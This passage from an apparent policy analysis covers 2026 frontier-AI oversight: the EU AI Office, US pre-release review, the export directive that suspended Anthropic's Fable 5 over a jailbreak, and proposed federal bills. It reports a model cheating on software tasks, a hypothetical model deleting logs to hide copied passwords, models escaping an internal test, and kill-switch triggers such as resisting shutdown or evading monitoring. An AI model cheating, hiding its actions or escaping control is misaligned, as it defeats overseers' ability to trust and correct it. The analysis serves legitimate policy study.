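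Politicians and campaigners disagree about how the AI Office should use its limited staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the office should avoid "niche concerns" and work closely with the officials who regulate online platforms. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned against focusing only on cyberattacks and loss of control and neglecting fundamental rights. The investigations now in preparation would push the office toward the risks she fears will crowd out the others.

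The Commission must also consider how the US government will react to action against two American companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had treated earlier EU digital rules.

Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, suggests how long a case might take. The Commission gained power over such platforms in August 2023, opened its first proceedings against X within months, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. It had more staff for that work than the AI Office has, and years of experience from competition cases. At the same pace, a case opened against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter would finish around the end of 2028, after both companies had replaced the models involved many times.

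## Going through United States government review before release

No federal statute requires a developer to show the US government a model before release or to wait for an answer. But in June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models for 19 days after a letter from the Commerce Department, and OpenAI limited a launch because the White House asked it to.

The first federal rule for frontier models required companies to share information but not to get approval. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make companies tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights, and how it did in safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced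 Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some testing continued under agreements that gave a Commerce Department agency access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

Trump's own order, published as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review. They had to develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities and choose the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models reach that level after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a framework with three steps:

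1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as covered.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

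The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public launch. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so the whole process could take much longer than a month. An earlier plan had a 90-day window, but Trump dropped it after industry leaders argued it would slow American companies relative to China, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

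Because the order has no compute threshold, a developer cannot work out for itself whether a model is covered. A small model with exceptional hacking skills could qualify, but the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not count, because the tests measure only cyber skills.

The order's clause disclaiming mandatory licensing begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only the part of the order that sets up the review. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its authority over exports.

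### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations that were using it to find and fix software flaws. Two months earlier, Anthropic had withheld a predecessor, Mythos Preview, from the public.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy later filed in a lawsuit over government secrecy. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

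The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

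The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its later tests found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

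Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the government has published no evidence against it. The R Street Institute also points out that the government put no similar controls on GPT-5.5. Officials might still have worried that one gap in the safeguards meant there were others. Anthropic had said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

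The government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to collaborate on future releases and to notify the government of malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

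Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for the testers' research. These promises resemble the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but Anthropic made them at the end of a shutdown it had not chosen.

Legion LegalTech, the customer that challenged the directive in court, had built its legal software on Fable 5. Its June 23 suit relied on two trade statutes and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off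 commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court answered that question, and a future directive could also end before a judge rules on it.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security privately notify a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new regulation. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

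Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the legal authorities cited in the letter fit poorly. One was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation on military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, or why a regulation about those countries justified cutting off a user in Canada.

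The letter covered both sending the models out of the country and "deemed exports". A deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer from India opened a controlled model's weights in a San Francisco office, that would probably be a deemed export to India.

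Weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. An ordinary customer of Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights or the source code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release. On that reading, the department could restrict foreign employees who handle the weights, but not foreign customers in the United States. Rozenshtein warns that a control on employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the security problem.

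The government's best argument is that a foreign laboratory could distill a model by training on its answers, without obtaining the weights. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 29 million exchanges to extract Claude's capabilities, according to the Center for AI Safety. If export controls exist to keep a capability out of foreign hands, the government can argue that they should apply to a model's answers as well as its weights.

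The bureau's treatment of cloud computing undercuts this argument. A foreign customer who runs calculations on an American server receives the results, not the technology inside the server, and the bureau has classified this as a service outside the export regulations. Using an AI model online looks very similar. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such access, although a vote by one chamber is weak evidence of what an older statute means.

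The rules for ordinary software provide another counterargument. Computers run object code, which people mostly cannot read, but with enough effort an expert can reconstruct the readable source code from it, much as a laboratory can reconstruct a model's abilities from its answers. The regulations nevertheless exclude object code from deemed exports. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the possibility of distillation should likewise not make a chat a release. The comparison works best for foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad can still be an export, so the cloud precedent matters more for users abroad.

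The risk of distillation also does not justify such a broad order. Someone who asks Fable 5 ten questions a day cannot copy it, so a rule aimed at distillation could limit only the accounts that send enormous numbers of requests.

Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, in which the models' answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such software might qualify as technology, and the user clearly receives it. But the Commerce Department restricted whole models rather than particular answers. To defend that choice, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

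Anthropic could have argued that the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. But that would have fit poorly with its better argument, that customers never receive the model when they use it. If Anthropic has not distributed the model to its customers, it is hard to call the model widely available.

Other legal powers would not have helped the government much. The AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights no longer existed. Sanctions law can cover services, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services for Russia. But Congress barred the government from using that law to restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

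Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, called the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay called it novel and uncertain. Their analyses differ less than these descriptions suggest, since both accept that export law fits the weights but express doubt that it covers ordinary use. Ordinary use was the part of the directive that affected nearly all of Anthropic's customers.

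### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

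OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it opened a preview to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch that day, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9.

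| Model | Restriction began | Public access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 12, three days after launch | July 1 | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26, the planned launch date | July 9 | 13 days |

Both delays were shorter than the 30 days of early access in Trump's order, but even a short interruption can be expensive. Suppose half of the invented developer's $2 billion in annual revenue came from one model. Losing that model for 19 days would cost about $52 million in revenue, close to the developer's $60 million maximum fine under the EU AI Act and 52 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. A planned delay would do less damage than a sudden shutdown, because customers would not yet have built products on the model.

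The government's concern with GPT-5.6 was cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment. A review focused on hacking skills could easily miss that kind of behavior.

### The unpublished framework

The White House completed its framework by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but did not release it. The framework is unclassified, although the thresholds in the cyber tests are classified. Protect Democracy quotes an official saying of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

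On August 4, White House staff went over the framework with selected companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people who had heard about the meetings, reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework was expected to set confidentiality, security and intellectual property rules for the government's access. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way.

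The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is odd from a safety point of view because developers cannot recall them if a problem appears. Officials told the companies that they were considering extending it to these models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

Attempts to obtain the text have mostly failed. Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. The first release contained 132 pages, with nearly everything of substance blacked out (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The cyber director's office then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office withheld all 30 of its records, 60 pages in total, partly on national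 security grounds (Reed (2026), *White House withholds AI testing framework records*).

Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

If the tests were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which skills the government does not check. These risks justify keeping the tests secret, but not the procedure, such as who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can object. Protect Democracy says it wants only this unclassified procedural material and the names of the participants.

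Secrecy also favors the companies that attended the meetings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A smaller laboratory cannot prepare for a review whose terms it has not seen, and a software company cannot learn how its competitor became a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed other unknowns, including whether a developer in the program may still share a model with foreign governments. The answer matters to any company that also works with British testers, as Anthropic did before releasing Fable 5.

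### Whether this amounts to licensing

A developer that ignores the review under Executive Order 14409 breaks no law, so the order does not create a licensing regime, under which an activity is unlawful until an authority permits it. After reporters wrote that the White House had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official told Axios in *Scoop* that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

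The Fable 5 directive meets the definition, but it covered only two models from one company and lasted only 18 days. During that time, Anthropic needed a license before it could give a foreign national access to them. Lutnick ended the requirement in a letter of June 30, writing that a license was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

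GPT-5.6 falls between the two. OpenAI could lawfully have launched it to everyone on June 26, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the export controls are an implicit threat behind every later request, so the review is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI had been discussing its release with the administration since before the Anthropic directive, which suggests it might have cooperated anyway. Still, "de facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July, when a developer delayed a launch until officials were satisfied, although no statute required it to. It is harder to judge whether the term still fits in late 2026, because the government has not disclosed which later models it reviewed or whether it asked any developer to wait.

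Critics across the political spectrum worry most about arbitrary power. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or blocking a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Such abuses would be hard to detect under secret rules. The administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's technology added to suspicions that the administration had singled Anthropic out. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public will not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind any decision. The R Street Institute expects future administrations to reuse the export tool against any company that becomes inconvenient, and thinks foreign governments will respond by building their own AI.

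Heath (2026) made a related criticism days before the directive, writing in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Rulemaking is slow, but it requires an agency to publish its reasons and gives companies something specific to challenge in court.

Many of these critics would accept some form of government review. Protect Democracy wants rigorous testing of frontier models, and the Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily if the law required disclosure and allowed companies to go to court. Even on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must write the standards if the federal government is going to control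 whether models are available.

The administration's best defense of its informal requests is that they work quickly. Models with serious hacking skills arrived in the spring of 2026, and Congress could not have written a licensing law by June, but informal requests let officials examine GPT-5.6 in under two weeks. That argument is good for a first emergency but weakens with each later model, because the government has now had time to publish a procedure and ask Congress for the power to enforce it.

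### How the invented developer should respond

The hypothetical developer plans to offer its model online and keep the weights private, so the model could be covered if it is good enough at hacking. The company cannot tell from its training compute whether the model is covered, so it would have to ask. It could lawfully decline review, but if someone later found a serious jailbreak, officials who had never seen the model would have less reason to trust what the company said about it, and the Commerce Department could send another letter.

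The company should therefore probably take part if its own tests show advanced cyber skills. If the government used its full 30 days and trusted partners then had the model for two weeks, the company would have to hand over the model 44 days before the public launch. It should get the terms on confidentiality and intellectual property in writing before doing so. If the partners were ordinary paying customers, the company's California transparency report would be due when their access began.

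The Fable 5 case also gives the company a reason to verify its customers' nationality and record which employees can access the weights. Anthropic had to shut down worldwide because it could not separate its American users from everyone else. A company that could do so might keep its domestic business running under a similar order. But checking nationality would add cost and require sensitive information that many customers would rather not give. Keeping an older model ready as a substitute would be cheaper and would help customers everywhere.

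## Writing a federal law: licensed auditors, emergency orders and preemption

The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models strengthened the case for a federal statute on frontier AI. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that without one, officials will keep improvising with powers Congress designed for other purposes. Drafters would have to decide which developers to cover, whether to require approval before release, who inspects, who can stop a model, and which state laws to preempt.

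The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed bipartisan attempt at a federal law. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to the record of the US House of Representatives. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June.

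### Three tiers of developer

The act would cover every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and would add duties as companies grow.

| Tier | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; obey emergency orders |
| Large | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it; register every year |
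| Very large | Retain a licensed auditor to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

The hypothetical developer is in the middle tier but could move to the top one. If its revenue stayed at $2 billion a year, its cumulative revenue would pass the top tier's $5 billion threshold within three years. It would then enter that tier if it also spent $10 billion on AI over 36 months, or about $3.3 billion a year.

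Most of the middle tier's duties resemble those in state law, with two important differences. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a vague framework might no longer be enough. And the theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control of a model would no longer have to hurt someone to count as a critical safety incident. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack, which fell below California's threshold, as a loss of control.

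### Whether to require approval

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model without government approval once it had filed and published the required documents. Under a licensing regime, the developer would also have to wait for that approval. Supporters of licensing often compare it to drug approval. A drug company tests a new medicine on small groups and then larger ones, and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration. The agency then weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use. A standard review takes roughly ten months to a year, and selling the drug before approval is illegal.

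AI developers, like drug companies, know their products best and have a financial reason to be optimistic about them, so it makes sense to demand evidence before the sale. But approval is harder to carry out well for AI. A drug has a fixed composition and a stated use, while a general-purpose model has countless uses and its developer keeps changing it. A trial with 10,000 ordinary users would also reveal little about the risk from one person who wants to make a pathogen. Approval is still easier to justify for AI than for drugs, because a misused model can harm people who never used it, while a drug's side effects mostly harm patients who chose to take it.

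The best argument for licensing is that some harm is irreversible. A company that can correct its mistakes can release a product and learn from experience. But nobody can recall published weights or undo a pandemic. Money would not make up for the harm either, and the hypothetical developer's $20 billion of assets would cover only 2 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. Opponents can reply that delay also causes permanent losses, as when a patient dies before a model helps find a cure. So this argument for licensing is convincing only where tests show a real chance of catastrophe.

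Critics who think AI rules protect incumbents have more reason to worry about licensing. Established companies can lobby for approval criteria that their own models already meet, while a newcomer earns nothing until it is approved. A high compute threshold would spare small start-ups. At the chip speed assumed earlier and an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the invented developer's training run would have cost about $153 million. But the threshold would not help a well-funded challenger. Public criteria and equal deadlines would help more, although they would not remove the cost of waiting for approval.

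Another objection is that the government lacks the expertise. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. But he argues that expertise takes years to build, so the government should start before the need is urgent. The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing center. The FRONTIER Act sets no budget for its new office, so it would be hard to build a competent licensing agency on it.

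The cost of delay is the easiest to measure. If half of the invented developer's revenue depended on a new model, a ten-month review would cost it about $830 million, and the model might be out of date by the time it was approved. But reviews can be faster. The government tested GPT-5.6 in under two weeks. Drug law also has a quicker procedure for human trials, which may generally begin 30 days after the company files its plan unless the agency objects. A similar rule for AI would cost the invented developer about $82 million. If the reviewing agency had too few staff, however, a short deadline could make the review a formality.

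Requiring approval before release is easiest to defend when the release cannot be reversed, especially when a developer publishes the weights of a model that has shown dangerous abilities in tests. If the developer can still switch the model off, audits and the power to issue emergency orders might provide much of the same protection with less delay, as long as someone notices the danger in time.

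### Constitutional limits on an approval rule

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censorship board had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow a prompt ruling by a judge. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech and struck down a licensing rule for exporting it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rule before the court ruled again.

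The government could argue that model weights work like machinery because people run them rather than read them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld restrictions aimed at what the code does. An approval test based on measured abilities, such as the ability to break into a power grid's controls, would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than a test of whether a model's answers are biased or misleading.

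Under the major-questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a broad reading of an old clean-air provision. The Commerce Department would therefore take a legal risk if it based a general licensing system on export law, or on the FRONTIER Act's power to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Congress could solve that problem by granting the approval power explicitly, but the First Amendment would still apply.

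### The licensed auditor

The FRONTIER Act would use independent verification organizations, which are private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department, instead of requiring approval. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and championed this approach, welcomed the bill. The yearly audit for large developers would check only whether a company followed its own framework. For very large developers, the licensed auditor would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for internal use.

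The legal test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. In its simplest form:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of the loss

Suppose a model is expected to bring $30 billion in benefits but could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 4 percent the expected loss is $40 billion and it fails. An auditor would struggle to tell those two probabilities apart, because there are no past disasters of this kind to count. The test also lets benefits to the developer and its customers offset risks to everyone else.

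The text from the US House of Representatives sets out the procedure:

1. At least every six months, the auditor sends a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. It lists weaknesses and recommends corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the auditor what it has done or will do.
3. Within seven more days, the auditor gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
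4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the department a summary with the auditor's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the auditor decides that poor safeguards have created an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The model could stay online during that time. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the secretary would then consider an emergency order. The secretary could act before the 72 hours were up, but would not have to act at all.

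The procedure is weaker when a danger is serious but not imminent. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire an auditor, give it access, respond to it or publish its report, but not for rejecting its advice. Bullock criticized the Great American AI Act for the same gap. The FRONTIER Act does tell the Commerce Department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might help, but it sets no clear penalty for breaking them.

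The act would also protect licensed auditors from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Victims could not demand an auditor's documents until the court had considered a motion to dismiss. If a cyberattack caused $2 billion of damage but hurt nobody, the owners of the damaged property could sue the developer, which gets no immunity, but not the auditor, even if the auditor had knowingly approved useless safeguards.

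The immunity has a practical purpose. Few auditors could insure themselves against a billion-dollar claim, so without it there might be none to hire. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and Bullock warns that auditors in such a market compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Bullock thinks that under Illinois's law, only the prospect of being sued after a disaster would discourage a developer from hiring a lenient auditor. The FRONTIER Act would leave developers open to such suits, but the main threat to auditors would be losing their licenses. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an auditor's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. Replacing the immunity with a cap on damages would keep some financial pressure on auditors while leaving the risk insurable.

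### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The section would apply to all three tiers, so it would cover the invented developer even though the company has no licensed auditor. An order could stop training, release or internal use, or bar only certain users or purposes. It would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its output, unless the order excluded them.

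The secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, and could follow it with a final order based on a full written finding. This procedure differs from the June letter to Anthropic on almost every point.

| | Commerce letter, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Export control | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Reasons | No detailed explanation of the security concern | Preliminary basis at first; written facts and reasons for a final order |
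| Warning | 90 minutes to comply | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time |
| Scope | Access by foreign nationals, including employees | Any or all development, release or internal use |
| Duration | Until the department ended it, after 18 days | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable after a new finding |
| Way to end it | No published criteria | Criteria stated in the order; decision on a request within 14 days |
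| Hearing | None | On request, with a decision within 30 days; the secretary must show adequate evidence |
| Court review | No special procedure | Federal court in Washington, generally only after a final order |
| Publication | Bloomberg published the letter | The department publishes final orders, with redactions; Congress receives every order within three days |

Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on the hypothetical developer on April 1, 2027, and the company requested a hearing the next day. The decision would be due by May 2. If the secretary issued a final order that day, it would last until July 31 unless the secretary renewed it or ended it early. If the suspended model brought in half of the company's revenue, the four-month suspension would cost the company about $330 million in revenue. Disobeying would be riskier, since fines could reach $10 million a day and people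 who willfully violated the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The weak point is access to the courts, because a judge could not normally review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A shutdown as short as Anthropic's could therefore end before any judge examined the evidence. A company could still argue that the section itself is unconstitutional, and the lack of early review would support that argument if courts treated a model as speech. A court reviewing a final order would ask whether the secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully.

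The June letter might not have qualified as an emergency order under the bill. The secretary would have needed to find that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. The known jailbreak had produced code to exploit only one software flaw.

Section 8 would also forbid the president and every agency from using other laws to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue to block such an action. But officials could give a different reason for the restriction, such as preventing foreigners from obtaining a lesser cyber capability. To end surprise letters like the one Anthropic received, Congress would need to broaden this clause or amend export law.

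### A kill switch and a ban

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the stopping power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The invented developer's run would cost about $153 million, so the bill would cover the company if it earned enough from such systems. The company would then have to be able to cut off users or shut the model down, and would have to report incidents within 15 days.

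The department could order a shutdown or a milder step only after an incident had occurred. Qualifying incidents include:

- a model that resists a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a model that hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

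Several of these require no injury. In the invented incident of March 2027, the model deleted log entries to hide that it had copied passwords, which would probably be enough.

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill appeared days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. In August Lieu cited further hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass it that year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it may not cover the hack, because OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test. The department could argue that the hack took place outside the test because the models had left the controlled environment. The drafters should specify in the bill whether it covers such cases, since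 the hack is their main example.

A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and if the department did not respond for five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a second order as it would have to under the FRONTIER Act. But a shutdown order would have no expiry date, and the bill does not require the department to give the company written reasons. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day.

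*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). This is the only one of the three bills that would create a licensing regime.

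*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, argues that the law should hold companies to their promises to stop if the technology outpaced their safeguards. It says the companies had taken no meaningful steps to keep those promises, although OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run two weeks earlier.

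The ban may cover more than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, which the sponsors say current models have. On that reading, the bill would outlaw leading models already in use, and possibly the invented developer's too. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, even if they were only reckless.

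Some supporters may want this result because they think the danger lies in the research that leads to superintelligence. But the bill would then ban much of today's frontier AI, and its sponsors should defend it as a ban. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI designing and building better AI), hoping to attract Republicans. That bill would still have to distinguish automated research from the coding help that engineers use every day.

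| Bill | Approval before release | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | Commerce Department | Introduced in July and referred to two House committees; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July; not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, after a pause | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September; not law |

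All three bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. AI bills had already been moving slowly in the House. Saxena (2026) reported in September that 11 had cleared committee that summer but none had reached the House floor.

### The fight over state law

Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Companies want a single set of national rules, while opponents of preemption fear that Congress will remove state protections and put little in their place. In 2025 Republicans proposed using a budget bill to bar states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. A later compromise shortened the ban to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

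Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. The order could not repeal state laws, so California's SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

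The Great American AI Act offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but opposed it because its preemption was too broad.

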